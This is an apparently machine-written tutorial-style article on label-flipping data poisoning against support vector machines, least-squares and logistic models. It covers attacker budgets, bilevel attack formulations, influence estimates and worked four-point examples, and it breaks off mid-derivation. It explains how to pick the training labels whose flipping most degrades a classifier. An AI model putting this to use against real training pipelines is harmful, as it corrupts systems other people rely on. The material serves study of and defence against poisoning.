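# Label-poisoning attacks on the most influential training points, and how the attacker's budget shapes the damage

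## Label flipping, support vector machines and the attacker's budget

In a label-poisoning attack, someone corrupts the labels of training examples so that the model trained on them makes mistakes. In supervised learning, a program receives a training set of examples, each with features (the words of an email, say) and a label (spam or legitimate), and fits a rule that predicts labels from features. A label flip is an attacker's change to the label of one training example that leaves its features unchanged. Nothing in the data marks the new label as false, so the program fits it along with the true ones.

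The harm depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tested a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. They generated 100 training points that a straight line separates well, flipped 20 of the labels, and measured the retrained classifier's error on 800 other points. The error was 1.8% without flips, 1.9% with 20 random flips, and 21.8% with 20 flips chosen by their algorithm. SVMs are well suited to studying the choice of labels because a trained SVM gives every training point an explicit weight, and these weights seem to show which points to target.

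### Flips, added points and triggers

Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines as any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. In malware detection, for example, attackers can upload files to a threat-sharing platform, and antivirus signatures supply the labels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, injected crafted points into an SVM's training data to raise its test error.

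In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained model then tends to assign that label to any image with the patch. The attacker normally needs control over test inputs as well as training data. Backdoor attacks can overlap with label flipping, though. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) is about auditing training labels for backdoors that attackers plant through labels alone.

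The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that label flipping has a practical advantage for attackers because it leaves no strange-looking artefacts in the examples themselves. Only checking each example against its label would expose the flips.

Authors use the term "label flipping" differently. NIST also uses it for attacks in which an adversary generates new training examples with wrong labels. That attacker is stronger, because they can place mislabelled copies right beside a target, whereas an attacker who can only change existing labels has to work with the points already in the training set.

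Attackers can tamper with labels wherever outsiders supply them. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a collaborative spam filter that learns from user feedback, where anyone with an email account protected by the filter can mislabel the mail they receive. It also mentions PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files whose users were asked to validate its decisions, and classifiers for "crowdturfing" sites (marketplaces for paid spam campaigns), where site administrators can pollute the training data because it comes from their own websites. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert add crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which have limited quality control over their many anonymous workers. These are plausible routes of attack rather than documented incidents, and the experiments in both papers are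 simulations on synthetic and public datasets.

### How the subject began

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. Label flipping against SVMs began later, with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011). In what they called a preliminary investigation, they showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert the learning process. They also proposed a defence, which makes a simple correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities from which the SVM learns.

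A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the earlier heuristic with an optimisation problem that had an explicit budget. They also tested their attack on an SVM with the 2011 correction. The corrected SVM withstood random flips, but chosen flips still damaged it badly. Members of both teams then wrote the 2015 paper together, whose notation is more convenient for what follows.

### The support vector machine, step by step

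Take n training points x₁, …, xₙ with labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

and predicts +1 when the score is zero or more and −1 when it is negative. The vector w sets the direction of the boundary and the bias b shifts it. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and it grows as the point moves deeper into the correct side.

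Training needs a measure of how badly the classifier fits a point. SVMs use the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

A point with y·f(x) = 2 has a hinge loss of zero. A point with y·f(x) = 0.4 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, so its loss is 0.6. A misclassified point with y·f(x) = −1.5 has a loss of 2.5. The loss has no upper limit, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction can produce a very large loss.

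The primal problem, which is the SVM's training problem in its most direct form, balances these losses against the width of the margin:

minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The margin is the strip between the lines f(x) = −1 and f(x) = +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. C sets the penalty for margin violations. With a high C, the solution fits nearly every training label, true or false, while a low C allows more misfits in order to widen the margin. A label flip changes only the sign of one yᵢ in the sum, but it does damage by moving the minimum.

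The solution always has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, a weighted sum of the training points. The weights αᵢ are the dual coefficients, and one can find them directly by solving the dual problem:

minimise over α: ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

For the linear classifier K(x, z) is just the inner product x·z. The features enter the dual problem only through K, so one can swap in another kernel, meaning another function that measures the similarity of two points, and obtain curved boundaries without changing anything else. The decision function becomes

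f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Each training point pushes the prediction toward its own label, in proportion to its weight α and its similarity to the point being classified. The constraints on these weights also affect an attacker. No point can have a weight above C, and because the two classes must have equal total weight, changing one label generally forces other weights to change.

The most common curved kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

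K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²),

where γ is the width parameter. With γ = 0.5, two points at distance 1 have similarity 0.61, and two points at distance 3 have similarity 0.01. A large γ confines each point's vote to its near neighbourhood; a small γ spreads it widely. (Readers of the 2012 paper should beware that its γ is the price of margin violations and its C is the attacker's budget.)

At the solution, every training point falls into one of three groups according to its dual coefficient. *Incremental and Decremental Learning for Linear SVMs* (2007) sets out the conditions, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also use.

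| Group | Position | Dual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve vectors | beyond the margin, y·f(x) > 1 | α = 0 |
| Margin vectors | exactly on the margin, y·f(x) = 1 | α between 0 and C |
| Error vectors | inside the margin or misclassified, y·f(x) < 1 | α = C |

Support vectors are the points with α above zero, namely the margin and error vectors. An error vector can still be classified correctly. For example, a point with y·f(x) = 0.4 gets the right prediction but has the full weight C. Sorting the points this way also makes it possible to update a trained SVM without starting again. The method in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) adds training points one at a time while keeping these conditions true for all earlier points, and it can be run backwards to remove a point.

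In a small example, four points lie on a line, at −3 and −1 with label −1 and at 1 and 3 with label +1. With C = 1, the solution is w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at zero. The inner points, −1 and 1, are margin vectors with α = 0.5 each. The outer points, −3 and 3, are reserve vectors with α = 0, so deleting either of them would leave the classifier unchanged.

### The attacker's problem

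The attacker chooses a new list of labels y′. The flip budget L is the largest number of labels that may differ from the true ones. In the formulation of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, put into words, the problem is:

maximise over y′: the error of f′ on correctly labelled data

subject to: f′ is the SVM trained on the points xᵢ with labels y′ᵢ, and y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L points.

Robust accuracy is the same quantity from the defender's side, the accuracy on correctly labelled test data of a model trained on poisoned labels.

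Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level (bilevel) problem. The outer level picks the labels, and its objective depends on the result of the inner level, which is a complete SVM training run. The two levels have conflicting goals, since the defender's training minimises a loss while the attacker wants a classifier with as large a loss as possible.

The four points above show why retraining matters. Suppose L = 1. If the attacker flips the label of the point at 1, a margin vector, retraining moves the boundary to 2, and the new classifier gets one of the four original labels wrong. If the attacker flips the point at 3, a reserve vector, the solution becomes w = 0 and b = −1. That classifier predicts −1 everywhere and gets two of the four wrong. In this toy case, the more damaging flip is at a point whose dual coefficient is zero in the clean model, so an attacker looking for the largest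 coefficients would miss it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out more generally that any single flip may change the classifier, so an attacker who picks flips from the current classifier alone can choose the wrong ones.

The attacker cannot compute the error on all future data either, and has to use a stand-in. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use the poisoned classifier's hinge loss on the original training labels, plus the usual penalty on w.

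Trying every combination of flips is infeasible. An attacker can choose 20 labels out of 200 in about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways, and at a billion retrainings per second the search would take about 50 billion years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 points, which has more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation, while their approximate method took about three seconds.

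Clever algorithms can often avoid most of a large search space, so its size alone does not make a problem hard. The usual claim is that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The two SVM papers make this claim but do not quite prove it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert note that even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard, but a special case of a hard class can be easy. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe their version as an NP-hard subset selection problem and then turn to heuristics.

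A proof does exist for a close relative. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and also gives one chosen test point the label the attacker wants. They show that deciding whether this number lies below a given threshold is NP-complete. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of picking as few nodes of a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them:

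1. Each node becomes a training point with label −1, and each link becomes a training point with label +1.
2. The features make the score of a link equal to the weights of its two nodes plus the score of the test point.
3. The attacker wants the test point to come out negative. A link can then keep its positive label only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, and that requires flipping the node's label.

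The smallest set of flips that works is therefore a smallest vertex cover. As printed, the construction works only if the bias b is fixed at zero. If b can vary, a rule that adds up the features and subtracts 2 fits every original label and gives the wanted prediction without any flips. Adding more all-zero training points with label +1 than the budget allows the attacker to flip fixes this, so the theorem still holds. It does not cover the accuracy attack on an SVM, because it is about whether a suitable classifier exists, not whether training would produce it.

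Some versions of the problem are easy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an SVM with C small enough that the weights α stay fixed when labels are flipped. The prediction on a test point is then the sign of a sum with one term per training point, equal to its label times its similarity to the test point. Each flip reverses the sign of one term, so the best attack on that single prediction is to flip the largest supporting terms first until the sum changes sign. If four points contribute 4, 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 8; flipping the first brings it to 0, and flipping the second as well brings it to −6. For ordinary values of C, the problem is hard because the weights shift in response to each flip, so attackers use approximate methods such as the alfa family of attacks.

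### What limits the attacker

The simplest limit is the number of flips, L. Papers often state it as a percentage of the training set, so the same L can correspond to different percentages. For example, 20 flips were 20% of the training set in the 2012 synthetic experiment and 10% in the 2015 one. Attackers who rank the points first may choose their L flips from a larger pool of the B highest-ranked points.

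A budget can also give each label its own cost. In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's formulation, flipping label i costs cᵢ, which they describe as the cost or risk from the adversary's viewpoint, and the total may not exceed the budget. In their experiments, however, they set every cᵢ to 1, so the budget is simply the number of labels flipped. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also assume equal costs, so both papers' results apply to an attacker for whom every flip costs the same. This assumption is generous to some attacks. A human reviewer would probably catch a blatantly wrong label on an easy example first, so a realistic budget would give that flip a higher cost.

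Attackers are also limited by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists this as C, γ and the training data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume this much knowledge because they want to measure the largest degradation that flips can cause, and they leave attackers with limited knowledge to future work. NIST likewise defends white-box analysis as a test against worst-case adversaries, but concedes that its assumptions are very strong. In NIST's terms, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to send it queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters, or data from the same source as the training set but not the set itself.

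Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, objected that earlier label attacks assumed full knowledge of the victim model, which is usually a black box. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, their method worked against black-box linear models, including SVMs and logistic regression. Gupta and colleagues also call their setting black-box, though their attacker sees the whole training set and knows that the victim will fit a linear classifier. Only the loss function, the training procedure and the final weights are hidden. An attacker who knows nothing can still flip labels at random, but NIST warns that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a model as a whole.

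### Accuracy attacks and attacks on one prediction

In the attack problem above, the attacker tries to raise the model's overall error. NIST calls this an availability attack, and other authors call it indiscriminate. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the model's predictions on one or a few test points and leave the rest unchanged. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the resulting model approves their loan.

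The budgets can differ widely. In a dataset of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a "0" that a linear classifier can read as a "4" after two training labels are changed. This means that some classifier could make the error, but actual training may well produce a different one. When they retrained classifiers on the altered labels for this dataset, the test points received the label the attacker wanted only 17% of the time on average. The rate was above 50% on most of their 15 datasets, usually with far more flips.

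Targeted attacks are also harder to notice. NIST observes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics because they lower overall performance. An attack on a small part of the data may not show up there. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a whole class, which trained a vehicle classifier to mistake trucks for cars. Flipping 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made the classifier mislabel 95.7% of trucks, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. That share also implies that the 48 flips changed roughly one in six truck labels.

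## What makes a training label influential

Papers on label poisoning use "influential" for three different properties of a training point. The first is a large dual coefficient α, which anyone with the trained SVM can read off. The second is influence by removal, which is how much the classifier changes when someone deletes the point and retrains. The third is influence by relabelling, which is how much it changes when someone flips the point's label and retrains. A label-flipping attacker cares about influence by relabelling, but coefficients are easier to obtain and most statistical work on influence concerns removal, so it is tempting to use one of the other two as a proxy.

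Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that points with higher dual coefficients are more critical to the decision boundary, and that attacking support vectors would therefore do more harm than attacking the points farthest from the boundary. This argument works fairly well for removing points, but for relabelling them it can give exactly the wrong order.

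*On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) traces unfair predictions back to training data. It considers separately the counterfactuals of how the model would differ if an example had a different label and how it would differ if the example had never been in the training set.

### Deleting a point and flipping its label

Deleting a reserve vector, a training point strictly beyond the margin, does not change the trained classifier, as Rosenberg proves in *SVM*. The point's hinge loss is zero at the solution and stays zero for any small change to the classifier. Removing the point therefore leaves the training objective unchanged near the solution, so the old minimum is still a local minimum. Because the objective is convex, that local minimum is also global.

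Deleting a training point that is not a support vector leaves an SVM unchanged. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* uses this fact to bound the leave-one-out error, which is the share of training points that the SVM gets wrong when each is left out in turn and the SVM trains on the rest. Only support vectors can contribute to that error, so it cannot exceed the share of support vectors in the data. Deleting a support vector does not always change the SVM, however. If the training set contains several copies of that point, the remaining copies can take over its weight.

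Flipping a point's label can affect a model more than deleting the point. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) write relabelling as a change to the training objective that subtracts the point's loss under the old label, as deletion does, and also adds its loss under the new one. For a reserve vector, the subtracted loss is zero, so the whole effect comes from the added loss, which is large. If a point has y·f(x) = m under its true label, its hinge loss after the flip is 1 + m (or zero if m is below −1), so the more confidently the clean SVM classified the point correctly, the larger the added loss.

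| Point in the clean SVM | y·f(x) | Loss before the flip | Loss after the flip, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve vector | above 1 | 0 | above 2 |
| Margin vector | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Error vector, correct side | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Error vector, wrong side | below 0 | above 1 | below 1 |

The last row shows a problem with ranking targets by coefficient. Points on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum coefficient, C, but flipping their labels brings them closer to agreement with the classifier, so an attacker would usually waste those flips.

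When a flipped label creates a large margin violation, retraining may move the boundary to reduce it or leave the boundary in place despite the loss. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues expect the boundary to move. They argue that flipped reserve vectors are more likely to become margin or error vectors in the new SVM, which draws the boundary toward them. One of their attacks therefore favours reserve vectors and avoids points with large coefficients.

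### The four points, recomputed

The four-point example from the previous section (−3 and −1 with label −1, 1 and 3 with label +1, a linear SVM with C = 1) is small enough to check by hand. If test points are spread evenly from −4 to 4 and the true boundary is at 0, each unit of error in the learned boundary misclassifies 12.5% of the test points.

| Change to the training set | w | b | Boundary | Test error |
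|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete the point at 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Delete the point at 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Flip the label at 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 25% |
| Flip the label at 3 | 0 | −1 | none | 50% |

Removing the point at 1 leaves −1 and 3 as the closest points of opposite class, so the boundary lies halfway between them, at 1. Flipping the label at 1 instead makes 1 and 3 the closest pair, so the boundary moves to 2. In both cases the boundary still separates the two classes and no point has any loss.

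Flipping the label at 3 makes separation impossible, because the one remaining positive point, at 1, now has negative points on both sides. The old classifier would now have an objective of 4.5, with ½ from the margin term and 4 from the loss at the flipped point. Classifying every point as negative gives an objective of 2, all from the loss at 1. A linear score at 1 is always the average of the scores at −1 and 3, so lowering the loss at 1 below 2 raises the combined loss at the other two points by at least as much. The total therefore never drops below 2, and w = 0 minimizes the objective. The flip also raises the flipped point's dual coefficient from 0 to at least ½.

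Relabelling the point at 3 does twice as much damage as relabelling the point at 1, even though only the point at 1 matters when the points are ranked by dual coefficient or by the effect of removing them.

The collapse to w = 0 does not depend on the choice of C. Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, call such a training problem degenerate and give an exact condition for it. If the smaller class has k points, the problem is degenerate when the points of the larger class can be given weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k and make their weighted sum equal the sum of the smaller class's points. Here the smaller class is the single point 1, and weights of ½ on −1 and ½ on 3 meet the condition.

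### The same reversal in other models

One might suspect that the reversal is a quirk of the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for reserve vectors. Least-squares regression, where every point has some effect on the fit, shows that it is more general. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the labels −1 and +1 and classifies by its sign. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the standard formula for deletion. Removing point i changes the coefficients by

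(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where X is the table of features, rᵢ is the prediction minus the label, and hᵢ is the leverage, a number that grows as the point's features stand out from the rest. Relabelling is simpler. The least-squares coefficients are a linear function of the labels, so a flip changes them by

−2yᵢ (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ.

The effect of flipping a label does not depend on the residual rᵢ. Removing a point that the line fits perfectly does not change the line, but flipping the point's label changes it as much as if the line had fitted the point badly.

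On the four points, the clean fit is f(x) = 0.4x. Deleting the point at 1 moves the boundary to 0.6, and deleting the point at 3 moves it to −0.33. Flipping the label at 1 moves the boundary to 1.67, for an error of 21%. Flipping the label at 3 moves it to 5, outside the test range, so the classifier again labels every test point negative and the error is 50%. The point at 1 therefore ranks first for removal but falls behind the point at 3 for relabelling, as in the SVM.

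Yang and colleagues compared relabelling training points with removing them on three real datasets, using logistic regression, which fits a probability to each label. For a given test point, they looked for the smallest set of training points that would change the model's prediction if altered. Their relabelling method needed far fewer points on all three datasets than two earlier methods that remove points.

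| Dataset | Training points | Relabelled, on average | Removed, on average (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 and 965 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 and 713 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 and 769 |

The logistic loss explains much of this gap. Deleting a point removes a pull on the model roughly proportional to the model's error on that point. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, that error is 0.1. Flipping the label changes the pull by 1, ten times as much. The set sizes are approximate because the method relies on estimated influence. When Yang and colleagues relabelled the sets they had found and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features.

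Measuring a label's influence by removing it is still right for some tasks, such as finding the labels that already distort a model. If a false label is hard for the model to fit, deleting it has a noticeable effect. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, then ranked the training emails by the estimated effect of removing each one on the model's error on that same email. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss. But an attacker starts with correct labels and wants to know the effect of making them false.

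### When the example misleads

With only four points, flipping one label changes a quarter of the labels. Rifkin and colleagues say that one should never expect to meet a degenerate SVM in practice, because the condition on the data is so strict. They also show that adding a single point can make any SVM problem degenerate, but an attacker who can only flip labels cannot add one. When the two classes are far apart, the added point must also be an extreme outlier, and the distance it needs grows with the size of the smaller class.

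The effect of a single flipped label shrinks quickly as the training set grows. With three copies of each point in the training set, twelve in all, flipping the label of one copy at 3 leaves the solution at w = 1 and b = 0, so the boundary does not move. The flipped point gets the maximum weight, C = 1, but the correctly labelled points can offset it. The total weight at 1 rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the total at −1 rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The flipped point would have to lie at 15 or beyond to make this larger problem degenerate.

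Bal and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they say that soft-margin SVMs are robust to outliers, and they add that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot. The cap on each point's weight protects the model against a single distant flip, but also against a single flip near the boundary. For example, flipping one of the three copies at 1 also leaves the boundary at 0. How easy a flip is to spot doesn't change its effect once it is in the training set.

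A label's influence also depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, a point's influence on w grows with its distance from the origin, which is why the flip at 3 had such a large effect. With an RBF kernel, the influence of a flipped point fades with distance from that point.

This confines the damage only if the data are dense enough, because a flip can also shift the bias b, which affects every prediction. On the four original points with an RBF kernel and γ = 0.5, flipping the label at 3 still causes an error of about 37%, against 31% for the label at 1. The gap has narrowed, but neither flip stays local. If the kernel is so narrow that the training points hardly overlap, and C is large enough not to bind, b is the average label. Flipping one of n evenly split labels then shifts b by 2/n, which is 0.5 with four points and 0.01 with 200. In a large, dense dataset, a flip therefore changes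 predictions near the flipped point and hardly anywhere else.

RBF kernels are still vulnerable to many chosen flips. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which the influence function of such classifiers is bounded, meaning that a tiny amount of contamination has a limited effect wherever it lands. Others have recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF for this reason, but Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that the advice did not carry over to label flips. On data with a parabolic boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. They add that a curved boundary may be easier to bend than a straight one. Bounded kernels limit the harm from extreme feature values, which an attacker who flips labels does not need.

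### One prediction or overall accuracy

Influence also depends on what the attacker wants to change. In the four-point SVM, flipping the label at 1 lowers the score of every test point by 2. Flipping the label at 3 changes the score from x to −1, a drop of x + 1. For a test point at 0.5, this drop is only 1.5, so the flip at 1 has the larger effect. For a test point at 3.5, the drop is 4.5, and only the flip at 3 changes the prediction. An attacker targeting a single borderline case would rank the two labels differently from one who wants to lower accuracy.

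On real data, a single training label can decide a prediction. Yang and colleagues mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 training examples in the hate-speech dataset and looked at test sentences that the resulting model got wrong. One was "We will never forget their heroism", which the model classified as hate speech. They traced the error to one mislabelled training example and found that correcting its label would reverse the prediction.

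The model's confidence in a prediction is an imperfect guide to how many label flips the prediction can withstand. In the same dataset, relabelling a small number of points would have overturned some very confident predictions. Test accuracy is not a reliable guide either. As the researchers raised the share of random label noise from 0 to 30%, accuracy hardly fell, but the average number of labels needed to change a prediction dropped markedly.

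### Flips that reinforce or cancel each other

An attacker with a budget of L flips needs the set of L labels that does the most harm together, which may differ from the L labels that do the most harm individually. With the four points, flipping the label at 1 causes an error of 25%, and by symmetry so does flipping the label at −1. Flipping both gives w = 1/3 and b = 0. The two flips' effects on the boundary cancel, so it returns to 0 and the error is zero. Flipping the labels at −3 and 3 together gives w = −1/3 and b = 0, which leaves the boundary at 0 but swaps the classes, so the classifier gets every test point wrong.

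Most of the theory of joint influence is about removing points. Hu and colleagues describe cancellation under removal too, as well as amplification, in which removing a group has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each point alone. In least squares, removing all c copies of a point with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For five copies, each with leverage 0.1, the factor is 9 rather than 5, because when only one copy is removed, the others keep the fit close to where it was.

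Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use the term masking for points that look unimportant until others are removed. In their five-point regression example, the most influential single point is not among the three points whose joint removal changes the slope most, so a greedy method, which takes the most influential single point first and never reconsiders, cannot find those three. The same problem can arise when choosing training examples. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), a small neural network trained on images chosen by their individual influence scores did worse on test data than one trained on randomly chosen images.

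Flips interact less than removals in some models. In least squares, the features stay in place and the coefficients are linear in the labels, so the effects of several flips on a score simply add up, and the top L individual flips are also the best set for one prediction. The SVM with a very small C in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* behaves the same way. In an ordinary SVM, the ranking can change with the budget. The twelve-point version of the example, with three copies of each point, shows this:

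| Copies flipped | Error if they are at 1 | Error if they are at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |

An attacker who can flip two labels at one location does better near the boundary, but one who can flip three does better at the distant points. If the attacker tested each label separately, retraining the SVM every time, they would measure an influence of exactly zero for all twelve.

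## How influence is estimated for kernel machines

The most reliable way to measure a label's influence is to flip it, retrain the SVM and compare the two classifiers. For 500 training points, this takes 500 training runs, and testing every pair of labels takes nearly 125,000 more. An attacker who wants to rank all the labels therefore usually starts from one trained SVM and estimates how flipping each label and retraining would change it.

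Most of these estimates leave out part of the retraining, and the four-point example shows how each omission affects the result. The points at −3 and −1 have label −1, and the points at 1 and 3 have label +1. With C = 1, training gives w = 1, b = 0 and dual coefficients of 0.5 at the two inner points and 0 at the two outer ones. If the label at 1 is flipped, retraining gives w = 1 and b = −2. Flipping the label at 3 instead does more damage, and retraining then gives w = 0 and b = −1.

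### Freezing the coefficients

The cheapest estimate changes the label and nothing else. If every coefficient and the bias stay as they were, flipping label i reverses that point's term in the SVM's score, which changes the score at x by

−2 αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

For one test point, this takes one kernel evaluation per training point. The estimate is zero for every reserve vector because αᵢ is zero, so in the example it misses the effect of flipping the label at 3.

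The estimate is also poor for the flip at 1. The estimated change is −x, which would turn the old score of x into 0 everywhere, but retraining lowers every score by 2. At a test point of −2, the estimated change is a rise of 2, but the score actually falls by 2.

The error arises because the frozen coefficients no longer solve the SVM's training problem. The two classes must have equal total weight, but after the flip at 1 all the weight belongs to points labelled −1. The flipped point also violates the margin badly, so retraining would normally raise its coefficient, often as far as C. Freezing is least harmful for error vectors on the correct side of the boundary, because their coefficients are already at C and usually stay there after the flip.

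### Leave-one-out methods

A better estimate accounts for changes in the other coefficients. Classical methods of this kind estimate the effect of deleting a point, but they also apply to label flips, since flipping a label amounts to deleting the point and adding it back with the opposite label.

The procedure of Cauwenberghs and Poggio deletes a point gradually:

1. It lowers the point's dual coefficient toward zero in small steps.
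2. At each step, it adjusts the bias and the coefficients of the margin vectors so that those points stay exactly on the margin and the two classes keep equal total weight. A small linear system gives the adjustments.
3. It stops when some point is about to change group, for example because a reserve vector has reached the margin or a margin vector's coefficient has hit 0 or C. It updates the groups and carries on.

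The result is exact. When the procedure deletes the point at 1, the coefficients of that point and the one at −1 both fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and w falls from 1 to 0.5. The point at 3 then reaches the margin. Its coefficient rises as the deleted point's coefficient falls to zero, and the boundary stays at 1 for the rest of the deletion.

Cauwenberghs and Poggio estimate that testing the deletion of each training point takes about two passes through the data, with running time and memory similar to those of training. Memory use grows with the square of the number of margin vectors. Before their method, the alternatives were full retraining, which *Stopping Conditions for Exact Computation of Leave-One-Out Error in Support Vector Machines* calls impractical in all but the simplest cases, and bounds that are quick to compute but imprecise.

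The span estimate is a shortcut to the same quantity. Vapnik and Chapelle (2000), in *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines*, introduced the span of a support vector, which is its distance from the nearest point that the other margin vectors can form as a weighted combination, with weights that add up to 1. (The weights must also keep every coefficient between 0 and C.) If no other point changes group, deleting support vector p lowers its own score, measured toward its label, by

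αₚ Sₚ²,

where Sₚ is the span. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, give this rule and a closed form for the span when the SVM has no bias. With K_S as the table of kernel values among the margin vectors, Sₚ² is 1 divided by the p-th diagonal entry of K_S⁻¹. One matrix inversion therefore covers all the margin vectors.

Under this rule, even the effect of removing a point depends on its span as well as its dual coefficient, so a large coefficient is an imperfect guide to that effect. For example, a point with a duplicate among the margin vectors has a span of zero.

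For the point at 1, the only other margin vector is at −1, so the span is 2 and the rule predicts that the score falls by 0.5 × 4 = 2, from 1 to −1. Retraining gives a score of 0. The rule extrapolates from the first stage of the deletion, so it doesn't account for the point at 3 joining the margin halfway through. Cauwenberghs and Poggio say this extrapolation works in most cases, though not all.

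Chapelle and Vapnik acknowledge that the groups usually change at some point during the leave-one-out procedure, but say that few points are affected. They used the rule to predict test error on handwritten digits, with 317 training examples at a time, and on breast-cancer data, with 200. The predicted and actual error curves were almost identical, and computing the spans took about as long as training. These results average over all the points, so a few bad estimates hardly matter. An attacker needs accurate estimates for the few most influential points, whose removal causes the large changes that are most likely to move points between groups.

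To get the exact effect of a flip, one can run the gradual procedure twice, first to delete the point and then to add it with its new label. Deleting a reserve vector changes nothing, so the second run does all the work. For the point at 3, it goes like this:

- As the new coefficient rises from 0 to 0.25, the coefficients at −1 and 1 rise to balance it. The boundary does not move at all.
- The coefficient at 1 then hits its cap of C = 1 and can rise no further. As the new coefficient goes from 0.25 to 0.5, w falls from 1 to 0 and the classifier collapses.

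Any method that looks only at the start of this process will conclude that the flip is harmless.

### The derivative with respect to a label

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues estimate the effect of flipping a label by treating the label as a continuous number. They differentiate the SVM's optimality conditions to find how the trained model changes when a label moves slightly away from +1 or −1.

Let S be the set of margin vectors and let ℓ be the point whose label changes. At the solution, every margin vector s satisfies yₛ f(xₛ) = 1, and the weights balance, so that Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. Suppose that no point changes group. Reserve vectors then keep a coefficient of 0 and error vectors keep C, so only the margin vectors' coefficients and the bias can respond. Write α′ⱼ, b′ and f′ for the rates at which αⱼ, b and f change with label ℓ. The score changes at the rate

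f′(x) = αℓ K(x, xℓ) + Σⱼ∈S yⱼ K(x, xⱼ) α′ⱼ + b′.

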